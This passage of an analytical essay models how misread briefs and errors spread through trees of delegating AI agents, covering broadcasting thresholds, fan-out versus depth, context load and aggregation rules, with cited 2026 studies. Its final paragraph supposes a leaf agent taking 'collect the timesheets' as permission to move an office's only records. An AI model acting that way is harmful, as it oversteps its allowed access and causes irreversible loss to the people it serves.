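Lost value is one example of a bias, which is an error whose average isn't zero. Suppose each leaf's error consists of a part m that is the same for every leaf and an independent part with variance σ². Averaging makes the independent parts offset each other, but the average of N copies of m is still m. The average squared error of the result is

m² + σ²/N

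and only the second term falls as leaves are added. One leaf that includes lunch breaks barely changes the survey total. But if all 64 include them and each count is one eighth too high, so is the total, and it would be just as wrong with 64,000 offices.

An inherited error acts as a bias within its own branch. If a first-level child misreads "hours worked", all 16 of its leaves make the same mistake, and averaging their counts doesn't reduce it. The mistake shrinks only when the root combines the branch with three others that made different mistakes. If the root caused the misreading by using the same ambiguous phrase in all four briefs, the other branches may not help. Four identical errors at the first handoffs would contribute σ² to the variance, while four independent ones would contribute σ²/4.

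An agent can also be unbiased on average across many questions and still be biased on each one. Fortuna and Bertalanič had ten language models make rough estimates of quantities in physics, geography and demography, and averaged up to 30 answers from the same model to each of 529 questions. One model, Qwen3-8B, overestimated about as much as it underestimated across the whole set. But its answers to any single question clustered around a wrong value, so asking again mostly repeated the error. Across the ten models, bias on individual questions made up about 87% of the squared error, and averaging reduced the typical error by only about 6%. Some of the official answers were implausible, but with those questions excluded, bias still made up 82% of the squared error.

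These were small models answering one kind of question, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones. Still, agents that run on the same model can share most of their errors. Different models also share some errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that nine language models grading the same answers provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges.

### One instruction copied down the tree

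Some instructions can only be right or wrong, such as whether the survey should include overtime. Suppose the root decides that it should, and each agent passes this yes-or-no decision on to its children. At every handoff, the child gets it backwards with probability ε, and a second reversal further down would restore the original answer. Can someone who sees only the leaves' versions work out what the root decided?

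Mathematicians call this problem broadcasting on trees. It also arises in genetics, where the reversals are mutations, and in the physics of magnets. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, solved it for trees of any shape. For a regular tree, the leaves still carry information about the root's decision at any depth, however great, if

b(1 − 2ε)² > 1

This is the Kesten-Stigum threshold. At or below it, the information fades to nothing as the tree gets deeper, and the accuracy of even the best possible method falls toward that of a coin toss.

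We can derive the formula by writing "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. A child has its parent's value with probability 1 − ε and the opposite value with probability ε, so on average its value is 1 − 2ε times its parent's. After D handoffs the factor is (1 − 2ε)^D. As D grows, this factor approaches zero, so a single leaf provides almost no evidence about the root's value, but the number of leaves, b^D, also grows.

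Mossel, in *Survey*, a review of the problem, proves that the leaves are informative above the threshold by adding up their values. If the root said "yes", the expected sum is b^D(1 − 2ε)^D. If the leaves were independent, chance would typically move the sum by about √(b^D). The expected sum divided by this random variation is

[√b × (1 − 2ε)]^D

which grows with depth if √b × (1 − 2ε) is greater than 1. Squaring both sides gives the threshold. Inherited reversals make the leaves dependent and increase the random variation, so the true ratio doesn't grow for ever. Mossel's proof shows that above the threshold it levels off instead of falling to zero, so simply counting the leaves for "yes" and "no" beats a coin toss at any depth. (Taking a majority at each level on the way up is less effective and fails at error rates where the single count still works.)

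With a fan-out of 2, (1 − 2ε)² must be more than one half, so ε must be below 14.6%. With a fan-out of 4, ε must be below 25%. In a chain, which has a fan-out of 1, any error rate above zero eventually destroys the message. Rong He's estimate of one bad brief in 16, or about 6%, is well within the limit even for a fan-out of 2.

*Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (Mossel, Sly and Sohn, 2022) traces the threshold's name to work that Kesten and Stigum published in 1966. Proving that no method works below the threshold took much longer. Evans and colleagues describe how Spitzer claimed in 1975, in terms of magnets, that information about the root's value is always lost. Kamae published a counterexample two years later, but the exact threshold for regular trees remained open until Bleher, Ruiz and Zagrebnov proved it in 1995.

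Recovering the decision in this sense only means doing better than a coin toss, which may not be good enough in practice. A tree with a fan-out of 4, a depth of 10 and an error rate of 20% has about a million leaves. On average, 50.3% of them have the right version, a lead of about 6,300 leaves. If the leaves were independent, the lead would have a standard deviation of about 1,000, and the majority would almost never be wrong. Inherited reversals raise the standard deviation to about 7,500. By Ané's argument, no method of reading the leaves can be right more than 89.6% of the time, because the best guess from the root's four children is right that often and the leaves contain no further information about the root's decision. At an error rate of 1%, the limit is 99.97%.

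Mistakes by the leaves themselves matter much less, since nobody inherits them. For example, a leaf might understand that overtime counts but tick the wrong box. Mossel, Neeman and Sly (2016), in *Belief Propagation, Robust Reconstruction and Optimal Recovery of Block Models*, cite an earlier proof that such random errors do not change the threshold, as long as the leaves' reports are better than coin tosses. They also prove that far enough above the threshold, these errors do not reduce the accuracy of the best method when the tree is very deep.

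Instructions with more than two possible readings can be easier to recover. Mossel, Sly and Sohn show that with five or more, some recovery is possible below the Kesten-Stigum threshold. Lee (2026), in *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet*, studies the case where the number of possible readings grows without limit. Recovery then requires only that bλ be greater than 1, where λ is the probability that a child copies its parent's reading. With a fan-out of 4, recovery would still be possible if almost three quarters of the handoffs went wrong. This works because agents that go wrong independently rarely choose the same wrong reading, so when leaves in different branches agree, they have probably preserved the original. Real misreadings are unlikely to spread out so evenly. Most agents that misread "holiday pay" would probably choose the rate for working on public holidays,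 which makes the problem much more like one with only two possible readings.

Working out the root's instruction does not correct the leaves' work, either. In the 64-leaf survey with a 20% error rate, about 39% of the leaves would get the overtime decision backwards. Someone who looked at all 64 could probably tell what the root wanted, but the affected offices would still need a recount.

The threshold also applies only when the leaves hold copies of the same instruction, as they do with the overtime decision. In the payroll program, each leaf has a different subtask. If one leaf misreads how to value a day of leave, the other 63 have no copy of that brief and cannot be used to correct the error. A 20% error rate is below the 25% threshold for a fan-out of 4, but at that rate the chance that a payroll program with 84 handoffs contains no misreadings is about one in 140 million.

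## With the same number of leaves, is a wide tree safer than a deep one?

A company that needs 64 leaves can choose how to arrange them. In a flat tree, the root briefs all 64 leaves directly. In a binary tree, every delegating agent has two children, so each leaf is six handoffs from the root. The payroll tree, with a fan-out of 4, lies between them.

| Fan-out | Depth | Handoffs | Clean at ε = 1% | Variance of the average | Typical error of the survey total | Value lost at ε = 1% |
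|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 53% | 0.016σ² | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 72 | 48% | 0.141σ² | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 84 | 43% | 0.328σ² | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 6 | 126 | 28% | 0.984σ² | 4.0% | 5.9% |

The clean rate is (1 − ε)^M, and the variance is the sum of each level's contribution. The typical error assumes each handoff adds an error of about 4%. The last column assumes a misread brief makes everything below it worthless.

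If every handoff is equally risky, the flat tree is the safest under all of these rules, but by very different margins. Replacing it with the binary tree roughly halves the chance of a clean payroll program and multiplies the variance of the survey total by 63.

To see why, replace b^D with N in the formula for the number of handoffs, which gives

M = b(N − 1)/(b − 1)

The factor b/(b − 1) is 2 for a binary tree and close to 1 for a wide one, so no regular tree with a fan-out of at least 2 has twice as many handoffs as the flat tree. The same substitution turns the variance of the average into

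σ²(1 − 1/N)/(b − 1)

which makes the binary tree N − 1 times worse than the flat one. With 1,024 leaves, the binary tree would still have only about twice as many handoffs, but its variance would be 1,023 times higher. Each of the two handoffs at its top affects half the leaves, so the average of all its leaves is hardly more accurate than one child's reading of one brief.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) reaches the same formula for noise that enters on the way up the tree. In its model, leaves send estimates upward, every message adds some distortion, and each parent averages what it receives. If the leaves' own estimates are perfect and errors are independent, the variance at the root is exactly σ²(1 − 1/N)/(b − 1), where σ² is now the distortion per message. Depth therefore increases the variance in the same way whether the noise enters on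 the way down or on the way up.

### Siblings that make the same mistake

The 63-fold difference depends on siblings making independent errors. This is doubtful in a flat tree, where one agent writes all 64 briefs and may use the same ambiguous phrase in each. Suppose that 30% of the variance at each handoff comes from an error that all children of the same parent share. The variance of the average is then 0.31σ² for the flat tree, 0.62σ² for the payroll tree and 1.28σ² for the binary tree. The flat tree still has the lowest variance, but the binary tree's is only about four times as large and the payroll tree's about twice as large.

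If siblings all made the same error, the variance would be σ² for the flat tree and just under 2σ² for the binary tree. So the tree's shape matters a great deal for the survey only if siblings misread their briefs in different ways.

### Where to put the wide level

Trees need not have the same fan-out at every level. Suppose the company wants one layer of managers between the root and the 64 leaves. Four managers with 16 leaves each require 68 handoffs, and 16 managers with four leaves each require 80. At an error rate of 1%, the payroll program is clean 50% of the time with four managers and 45% of the time with 16, so fewer managers are slightly better. For the survey, more managers are better, because each manager's misreading affects fewer offices. The variance is 0.266σ² with four managers and 0.078σ² with 16.

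*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, a management science paper, also favours fan-outs that increase towards the bottom, as in the arrangement with four managers. It minimises the cost of wages and slow decisions, and its model does not include misreadings. When only delay matters, the best fan-out is the same at every level.

### When a manager has too many children

The comparison so far assumes the same error rate per handoff in every tree. But a root with 64 children may write hastier briefs than one with four and read the results less carefully. How much higher would the error rate per handoff have to be in the flat tree before it lost its advantage over the payroll tree?

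Under the weakest-link rule, a wide tree is not much safer than a deep one with the same number of leaves. The flat tree has 64 handoffs and the payroll tree has 84, so their clean rates are equal when the flat tree's error rate per handoff is about 1.3 times the payroll tree's. The flat tree's root has 16 times as many children, which is four doublings, so an increase in the error rate of only 7% per doubling would cancel the advantage.

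Under the averaging rule, the flat tree stays ahead until its error variance rises 21-fold. If misreadings become more frequent but no larger, their variance rises in proportion to their rate. A 1.3-fold to 21-fold increase in the error rate would therefore make the payroll tree better for the payroll program and the flat tree better for the survey. But with the shared errors described above, the flat tree would lose its advantage in the survey once its variance doubled.

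We can also work out the best fan-out if the error rate grows as a power of the number of children, b^γ. For small error rates, the expected number of misreadings is proportional to b^(1+γ)/(b − 1), which is lowest when

b = 1 + 1/γ

The best fan-out for the payroll program is about 11 if each doubling of the fan-out raises the error rate by 7% (γ of about 0.1), and about 4 if each doubling raises it by 23% (γ of 0.3). If the error rate is proportional to the number of children, the binary tree is best. For the survey, the flat tree remains best as long as errors are independent and the variance grows no faster than the number of children.

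Economists have studied this trade-off in firms. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn consider a firm with 100 workers. If each manager can handle ten people, instructions take two steps to get from the top to the workers. If managers can handle only five, instructions take three steps, but each manager has more time for each subordinate. They conclude that the net effect can favor either structure. For example, if managers with ten subordinates garble 10% of instructions at each step, 81% reach the workers intact. Managers with five would have to garble less than 6.8% at each step to do better.

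### How quickly do AI managers get worse?

Some evidence suggests that AI managers get worse under load, although none of it measures how the error rate of a brief changes with fan-out. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models plan work for a team. Each model received a set of subtasks, some of which needed the results of others. It had to assign the subtasks to agents and specify which results the agents should pass to each other. A simulator then scored the plan without running the agents.

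With 10 subtasks, the nine models left out between 0 and 0.43 necessary transfers per plan on average, and with 100 subtasks they left out between 0.07 and 22.7. Ren and colleagues also gave three of the models plans with up to 1,000 subtasks. As plans grew from 500 to 1,000 subtasks, the share of necessary transfers that Claude Opus 4.8 included fell from 98% to 44%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did about as badly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro included every transfer.

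For Claude and DeepSeek, the omission rate rose about 30-fold when the work doubled. If the error rate of briefs jumped that much, even the flat tree would lose its advantage in averaging. The jump also suggests that performance may drop suddenly instead of following the smooth curve I have assumed for b^γ, and that the drop comes at different sizes for different models. However, forgetting a transfer is not quite the same as misreading a brief, and these plans were much larger than one for 64 leaves.

 

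Load problems also appear in real coding runs. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) classifies what goes wrong when coding agents split up a job. Load imbalance, where the main agent launches too many subagents or gives each of them too much work, accounts for 20.6% of all the problems listed and 39.8% of those in Claude Code. In one run, Claude Code had subagents investigate ten aspects of a program it was meant to rebuild, then launched more agents to criticise the findings, and ended up with code that would not build. The category includes both wide fan-out and oversized subtasks, so these percentages don't show that fewer children would have helped.

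Fan-out also has a hard limit, because an agent can read only so much at once. Liu and colleagues express this limit as W/m, where W is the amount of text a model can take in (its context window) and m is the length of each child's report. They find that without this limit, a flat arrangement is always at least as good as a tree, because information passes through fewer lossy steps.

The context window limit probably doesn't matter for 64 leaves. Rong He found that subagents' reports in coding sessions averaged 5,054 characters. At about four characters per token (the unit in which models read text), 64 such reports come to about 80,000 tokens, which fits in a 128,000-token window. A thousand reports would come to about 1.3 million tokens, so a tree with that many leaves might need a middle level just to make the reports fit.

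### The attention tax and the handoff tax

An agent may get worse long before its context window is full. Anchan and Sen call the extra risk of failure from a fuller context the attention tax. A fresh agent avoids it but must work from a summary instead of the full record, which adds a different risk, called the handoff tax. Handing work over lowers the overall risk when the attention tax it avoids is greater than the handoff tax it adds.

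They measure both taxes as −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of failure, so that the risks of successive steps add up. In the simplest case, this number rises by λ for every token in the context. Each step adds k tokens, a summary has s tokens, and a fresh agent takes over after every step at a cost of h. At step t, a single agent carries k(t − 1) − s more tokens than a fresh one would, and so pays an attention tax of λ(k(t − 1) − s). Averaged over all steps after the first in a task of L steps, this is λ(kL/2 − s). It exceeds h when

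L > 2(h + λs)/(λk)

In Anchan and Sen's illustration, each step adds 400 tokens, a summary has 300 tokens, λ is 0.000005 and h is 0.02. The formula puts the break-even point at 21.5 steps, so a relay of fresh agents is better from 22 steps on. If accuracy doesn't fall as the context fills, λ is zero and a single agent is always at least as good.

Their bookkeeping experiment, described earlier, tested this comparison. As a single agent worked through a ledger, its failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens in its context to 71% with more than 36,000. From this curve and the measured handoff tax, they predicted that the relay would overtake the single agent at a depth of 10. (By depth they mean the number of transactions, not the number of handoffs.)

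The relay won at all three depths tested, by 19 percentage points with 20 transactions, 18 with 50 and 11 with 100. But no test came near the predicted crossover, and the uncertainty around it ran from 6 to 27 transactions. The experiment is good evidence that a crossover exists for this model and task, but it provides little evidence of where it is.

Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulator. When each agent could hold only 16,000 tokens, a team's results scored 0.30 higher than a single agent's on a scale from 0 to 1. At 128,000 tokens, the advantage was 0.007.

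The attention tax is a reason to expect error rates to rise with fan-out. In Rong He's data, a brief and its report totaled about 7,700 characters, or 1,900 tokens. At that size, four children would put about 8,000 tokens into the root's context, and 64 would put in over 120,000. On the ledger task, the failure rate rose from 7% at around 5,000 tokens to 11% at around 9,000. If the root's failure rate rose this fast, the flat tree would lose its small weakest-link advantage long before the root had briefed 64 children.

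The ledger may exaggerate the problem, since each transaction there can depend on earlier ones. In a pilot, Anchan and Sen gave the same small model arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its arithmetic failure rate barely rose, from 5.5% without the extra text to 6% with the most. But as the text grew, the model more often failed to follow an instruction at the very start to put its answer on a line of its own. It never left the line out without the extra text, but did so in 25.5% of answers with the most, usually after getting the number right. This is worrying for a busy manager, because losing track of an instruction is much closer to an interpretive error than an arithmetic mistake is.

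A root can avoid some of this load by writing all its briefs before any reports come back, or by having a script fill in the same template for every child. But a mistake in the template reaches all 64 leaves and doesn't average out.

### How many findings reach the root?

Rong He compares tree shapes for a research task, where the aim is to get as many findings as possible (facts, files or test results, for example) into the final answer. An agent that receives b findings keeps each one with probability Cb^(−δ). C is the probability that it keeps a finding that arrives alone, and δ measures how quickly the probability of keeping each finding falls as b grows.

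With k tiers of agents, each agent handles b = N^(1/k) items, and a finding has to survive k summaries. The probability that it does is C^k × b^(−kδ), which equals C^k × N^(−δ). There are also k − 1 handoffs on the way down, and the child understands its brief at each with probability μ. The expected number of findings in the final answer, which Rong He calls the yield, is therefore

Y = C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−δ)

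Here one tier means a single agent that does everything itself, and two tiers mean a root with subagents.

The shape of the tree affects only the first two factors. Smaller contexts lose less at each level but require more levels, and these two effects cancel exactly. Each added level then multiplies the yield by Cμ, which is at most 1, so a single agent always has the highest yield.

Rong He estimated the constants from records of real runs:

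| Constant | Estimate | Data |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.571 | 550 searches that returned a single result |
| δ | 0.34 | 98,768 web addresses found in 600 runs of research agents |
| μ | 0.939 | 1,012 runs of AI teams with labelled failures |

To estimate δ, he had to rule out the possibility that hard questions lead agents to find more sources and use more of them, so he compared sources that arrived when the agent had a similar number of chances left to open one. Of the sources that arrived with three to six chances left, agents eventually used 8% if the context held 5 to 15 sources at the time, and under 2% if it held more than 250.

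With these values, Cμ is 0.536, so each extra tier loses almost half the findings. Out of 64 findings, about 9 would reach the final answer with one tier, 5 with two and 2.6 with three. The absolute numbers are rough, since the median agent in the research runs found about 127 sources and used 8, whereas the formula gives 14. Agents may also drop findings because they are useless, which would make C too low and depth look worse than it is.

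The result depends on crowding following a power law. Rong He points out that a deeper tree can do better if agents summarise small batches almost perfectly and large ones badly. Suppose an agent keeps every item in a batch of up to eight but only eight items from a larger batch, and the root counts each subagent's whole report as one item. A single agent would then deliver 8 of 64 findings, while a root with eight subagents, each handling eight findings, would deliver all 64. His data don't show a lossless range like this, since C is well below 1.

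### Does a deeper tree protect the root from errors?

If depth only loses findings, the case for it has to come from somewhere else. Rong He argues that it protects the root's context, which lasts for the whole task. A wrong item there can mislead the agent until the end, whereas a subagent's context disappears when the subagent finishes. A single agent takes in all N items, but the root of a tree with k tiers takes in only N^(1/k) summaries. The chance that its context contains nothing wrong is

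(1 − ε)^(N^(1/k))

where ε is now the probability that an item is wrong, not the probability that a child misreads a brief. With 64 findings and an ε of 2%, the root's context is clean 27% of the time with one tier, 85% with two and 92% with three.

Multiplying the yield by this probability gives a score of 2.4 for one tier, 4.1 for two and 2.4 for three, so two tiers are best. In general, the best number of tiers is two or three for sessions of the sizes Rong He observed, and it grows very slowly. With an ε of 2%, it is two for 100 findings, three for 10,000 and nine for 10^16.

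The weak point is the assumption that an error in a subagent's context stays there. That holds if the subagent leaves the error out of its report, but often it will include it. Under the retention formula, eight subagents with eight findings each would pass on about 18 of the 64 findings. If they pass on wrong findings as often as correct ones, the root's context is clean about 70% of the time, not 85%. Two tiers still score best, but their score falls from 4.1 to 3.3. The root receives fewer wrong findings only because it receives fewer findings overall, and 2% of those it receives are still wrong.

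Misread briefs are a bigger problem. At one misreading in 16, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the eight subagents answers the wrong question. Rong He's formula counts this as lost findings, but the root also reads the report and may accept it as correct. If we count such a report as contamination, the score for two tiers drops to about 2, below the single agent's 2.4. This probably overstates the harm, because a misdirected report can still be useful. The advantage of a second tier therefore depends on how much harm a wrong report does, which nobody in this research has measured.

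A clean root context protects the payroll program even less. The leaves' code goes into the product whether or not the root reads it, so a misread brief can ruin the program even if no error enters the root's context.

### What people do in practice

Rong He compared his model with 7,244 sessions of the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Only 563, or 7.8%, started a subagent, and none contained subagents that delegated further. His formula for yield and clean contexts implied that 70% should have had at least two tiers.

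Cost explains much of the gap. A single agent keeps rereading its context, so its bill grows faster than the number of findings, but delegation also costs money. For the same money, two tiers deliver more findings than one only when a task has more than about 400 findings. Depending on the estimates used, between 0.7% and 11.3% of sessions were large enough to be worth splitting. The observed 7.8% falls within this range, but the range is too wide for this to be a strong test.

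This calculation leaves out how delegation protects the root's context. When Rong He put that back, using the 4.6% of tool calls that returned an error as ε, the model implied that almost every session should delegate. To match the observed rate of delegation, ε would have to be below 1 in 10,000. He doesn't believe hidden errors are that rare, and suspects the mismatch comes from the formula's all-or-nothing treatment of wrong items. A better version would reduce the answer's value gradually, but he has not built one. The recommendation of two or three tiers rests on the same formula, so I would give that recommendation little weight.

 

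The sessions also provide little evidence that anyone had found the best shape. Agents usually delegated near the start, if at all. A fuller context made them slightly less likely to delegate, although the attention tax is a reason to delegate more as the context fills.

### Experiments with deeper trees

Because those sessions contained no nested subagents, evidence about greater depth must come from experiments. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Daren Wang (2026) tested models that can call copies of themselves on parts of a long text. At depth 1 the copies had to do the work themselves, and at depth 2 they could delegate again. With the extra level, DeepSeek v3.2's accuracy fell from 85% to 70% at finding a hidden phrase, and from 42% to 34% on questions that required tallying most of the text. Kimi K2 stayed at 90% on the easier task and fell from 60% to 55% on the harder one.

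Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so the largest drop is only three questions. The number of calls could also change with depth, and some failures were only badly formatted answers. But one failure looks like an interpretive error. At depth 2, DeepSeek had to find the "special magic numbers" mentioned in a text, and it replied with the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

*Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compares human-designed hierarchies with ones designed by language models, for teams of agents with physical or simulated bodies. The human designs performed best. They were also the shallowest, with an average depth of 1.20, compared with 1.56 for designs by models working without a critic, and they spread subordinates more evenly among managers. The human designs may have been better in other ways too, so the comparison can't show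 that their shape caused the better performance.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for deep trees. It proves that a model with a limited context can solve much harder problems if it can call itself to any depth. With a fixed limit on depth, the model can do no more than a single agent that summarises its own work as it goes. The proof concerns what a model could compute in principle on extremely long tasks, so it has little bearing on whether to arrange 64 leaves in one level or three.

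## Which tasks follow which rule, and what lies between them?

The payroll program and the survey of hours are near opposite extremes, and many products fall between them. For example, a report with one bad chapter probably loses more than that chapter's share of its value, because readers start to doubt the other chapters, but it is rarely worthless.

### One formula for both rules

Suppose leaf i delivers a part of quality xᵢ, where 1 is perfect and 0 is worthless. The generalised mean, also known as the power mean, gives the value of a product with N parts as

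V = ((x₁^r + x₂^r + … + x_N^r)/N)^(1/r)

The exponent r sets how much the bad parts count. With r = 1, V is the ordinary average. As r falls, V moves towards the quality of the worst part, and as r rises, it moves towards the quality of the best.

Suppose 63 leaves of a tree deliver perfect parts and one delivers a part of quality 0.1. With r = −1, the formula averages the reciprocals of the qualities, then takes the reciprocal of that average. Each perfect part contributes 1 and the bad part contributes 10, so the sum is 73 and the combined quality is 64/73, or about 0.877. With r = −10, the bad part contributes 10 billion, which is almost all of the sum.

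| r | Name | Value of the product | Elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum (weakest link) | 0.1 | 0 |
| −10 | | 0.152 | 0.09 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.877 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.965 | 1 |
| 1 | Average | 0.986 | infinite |
| +∞ | Maximum (best shot) | 1 | just below 0 |

The formula divides by zero at r = 0, but as r approaches 0, V approaches the geometric mean, the 64th root of the product of the 64 qualities.

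The harmonic mean is much closer to a weakest-link rule than a plain average is, but it can still be high when one part in 64 is poor. In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, Charles Jones (2010) uses this family of rules to help explain why some countries are much poorer than others. A lower r puts more weight on whatever a firm does worst. For example, instructions for making socks are of little use to a factory that can't import knitting machines or keeps losing electricity.

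The last column of the table gives the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which economists use to measure how easily more of one input can replace another. Suppose a product has two parts of quality 1, and one of them drops to 0.5. To restore the product's value, the other part must rise to 1.5 under the average and to 2 under the geometric mean. Under the harmonic mean, its quality would have to be infinite. Many delegated tasks leave no room to compensate under any of these rules, because a part can't be better than correct.

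Some misreadings leave a part worthless, with a quality of 0, which makes the whole product worthless if r is zero or negative. If r is 0.5, one worthless part in 64 still leaves 97% of the value, and if r is 0.1, it leaves 85%. These misreadings therefore create a sharp boundary at r = 0, where the elasticity is 1. Every rule at or below the boundary has the same chance of avoiding total failure as the strict weakest-link rule, (1 − ε)^M.

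Kremer's O-ring rule multiplies the qualities of the parts, which gives their geometric mean raised to the power N, the number of parts. It is therefore not quite a generalised mean, although Jones describes it as the minimum case. If all the parts are equally flawed, every generalised mean equals their common quality, however many parts there are. A generalised mean therefore captures the harm from uneven quality but not the way small flaws multiply.

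### Weakest link, sum and best shot

The names of the extreme rules come from research on public goods, such as flood defences, which protect everyone in a community regardless of who paid. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also be the smallest contribution or the largest. The smallest determines the amount when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, so that any one person can limit the total, and the largest does when there is a single overwhelming prize that anyone's effort might win.

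In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates the rules with a city under attack. If the strength of its one wall depends on the builders' combined effort, their contributions add up. If the wall varies in height, only its lowest point matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters.

In a delegation tree, the best-shot rule applies, for example, when 64 leaves look for the cause of a crash and only one of them needs to find it. Misread briefs are then almost harmless. With ε at 1%, all 64 leaves of the payroll tree would have wrong instructions only about once in 100 million runs, because that takes misreadings in all four main branches. This figure doesn't include the chance that leaves with the right instructions fail to find the cause.

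Hirshleifer and Varian were mainly interested in how hard people choose to work under each rule. In Varian's model, adding people who differ in how burdensome they find effort makes a system more reliable if efforts add up, because the person who finds it least burdensome does the work. Under the weakest-link rule, it makes the system less reliable, because the person who finds effort most burdensome determines the system's reliability. If everyone is identical, adding people doesn't change the reliability of a weakest-link system. I would not apply these results to AI agents, because an agent that misreads a brief is not choosing to work less.

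Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, connect the rules with a formula much like the generalised mean, and call the intermediate cases "weaker link" and "better shot". Sandler (2006) calls such a rule an "aggregator" and applies the idea to military alliances and counter-terrorism, where different rules can require very different policies.

### Products that survive a few bad parts

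The generalised mean changes smoothly as parts get worse, but some products work normally until too many parts are bad and then fail. A guide to the tax rules of 64 countries might be worth publishing with two wrong entries but not with ten.

If each of N leaves independently goes wrong with probability ε, the chance that at most k are bad is

P(at most k bad) = Σ C(N, j) × ε^j × (1 − ε)^(N−j), summed from j = 0 to k

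where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j leaves out of N. With 64 leaves and ε at 1%, the chance of no bad leaves is 52.6%, the chance of exactly one is 34.0%, and the chance of exactly two is 10.8%. A product that survives two bad leaves therefore succeeds 97% of the time instead of 53%.

This assumes that the root briefs every leaf directly. In the payroll tree, a misreading at any of the 20 upper handoffs spoils at least four leaves, which is already too many. The guide succeeds only if all 20 go well and at most two of the 64 handoffs to leaves go wrong, which has a probability of 0.818 × 0.973, or 80%. Correcting the 20 upper briefs would raise this to 97%, a gain of 17 points, compared with ten when no errors were tolerated. Without those corrections, the success rate could not exceed 96% if the guide tolerated fewer than 16 bad leaves, because in 4% of runs at least one first-level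 child misreads its brief and spoils 16 leaves, a quarter of the guide.

The success rate also depends on whether the allowance grows with the product. A flat tree with 1,000 leaves and a fixed allowance of two bad leaves would succeed only 0.3% of the time, because it would have ten bad leaves on average. If the allowance grew in proportion, to 31 leaves, the tree would almost never fail. So a fixed allowance behaves like the weakest-link rule in a big enough tree, and a proportional one behaves more like averaging.

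Inherited errors remove most of the benefit of a proportional allowance. In the 1,000-leaf tree with fan-out 10 and depth 3, one misreading by a first-level child spoils 100 leaves, far more than the allowance of 31. That tree succeeds about 79% of the time, roughly as often as the 64-leaf tree with an allowance of two.

### Different rules at different levels

A tree can allow some errors near the leaves but none at the root, or the other way round. Suppose a builder prices a large job using the tree with 64 leaves and 84 handoffs. The root's four children estimate the costs of labour, materials, equipment and energy, each using prices that 16 leaves collect from different suppliers. An estimate is good enough if at least 12 of its 16 prices are right, but one bad estimate ruins the bid.

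With ε at 1%, all four estimates are good enough in 94% of runs. About two thirds of the failures involve a misreading at one of the four first handoffs. For example, a child might estimate the cost of buying equipment that the builder meant to rent, which makes all 16 of the child's prices wrong.

Suppose a company with subsidiaries in four countries orders a payroll program for each, and 16 leaves write each program. Any misreading makes only that country's program unusable. Each program depends on 21 handoffs, so it works with probability 0.99^21, or 81%. All four programs work in only 43% of runs, just as with the single payroll program. But the company gets 81% of the value on average, and has no working program in only about one in 760 runs.

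Tolerating failures helps more near the leaves, because 80 of the 84 handoffs are inside the four branches. Letting the root succeed despite one failed branch doesn't stop the branches from failing often.

Whole economies may mix the rules in a similar way. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models firms that need every step of their production process, so more of one step can't replace another. But the firms differ in how they use AI, and their combined output follows a rule that allows some substitution between human and AI-assisted work.

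### How to place a real task

Two questions help to identify which rule a task follows and to locate r. Is the rest usable when one part is wrong, and does excellent work elsewhere make up for it? Whether the fault shows when someone joins the parts together has nothing to do with r, but it often determines whether a misreading leads to a repair or the loss of the whole product.

Software such as the payroll program comes close to following the weakest-link rule, since fast code for ordinary wages doesn't make up for wrong holiday pay. Some faults show at once, as when the program won't start because one leaf's code expects a file that another leaf never creates. Interpretive errors are often harder to see, because code based on the wrong meaning of "holiday pay" may fit perfectly with the rest. By contrast, a website with 64 separate calculators loses little if one of them is wrong, as long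 as visitors still trust the others.

I would treat an important contract as close to weakest-link for the clauses where a lot of money is at stake, and closer to averaging for the rest. If a leaf misreads its brief and caps the supplier's liability at the wrong amount, the parties can sign the contract and work under it for years, because the error matters only when something goes wrong. This can make the contract look like an averaging task. But when the error does matter, excellent clauses about delivery dates don't make up for it, and the other side has every reason to look for the clause that serves it best.

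Which rule a literature search follows depends on what the customer wants to know. Suppose each leaf searches a different set of journals for studies of a drug. If the customer wants a general picture and one leaf searches for the wrong drug, the review loses about a 64th of its material. Other leaves may make up some of the loss, since the studies they find will cite some of the missing ones. But if the customer wants to know whether anyone has ever reported a particular side effect, one report found by one leaf is enough for a "yes", which is the best-shot rule, while a "no" is only as reliable as the worst search. A bad search is also very hard to notice once the results are combined, because nothing in them shows that a study is missing.

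A forecast is an averaging task if the root adds up amounts that the leaves estimate, such as sales in 64 regions. But forecasters often multiply estimates instead, for example by calculating next year's sales as the number of households, times the share that buy the product, times purchases per household, times the price. If one leaf reports monthly purchases rather than yearly ones, the forecast is too low by a factor of 12, however accurate the other three numbers are.

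Smaller errors in a multiplied forecast can partly offset one another, but they still accumulate rather than average out. If four independent factors are each typically off by 10%, their product is typically off by about 20%, whereas the sum of four equal-sized amounts, each also off by 10%, is typically off by only 5%. Someone who knows last year's sales might spot a 12-fold error, but nobody would notice a 20% error.

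### Usefulness and harm

The same tree can follow an averaging rule for usefulness and a weakest-link rule for harm. Suppose the agent at one leaf in the survey of hours interprets "collect the timesheets" as permission to move the only copies, and an office loses its records. The survey total is still nearly right, but the accuracy of the other 63 counts does not reduce the harm to that office.

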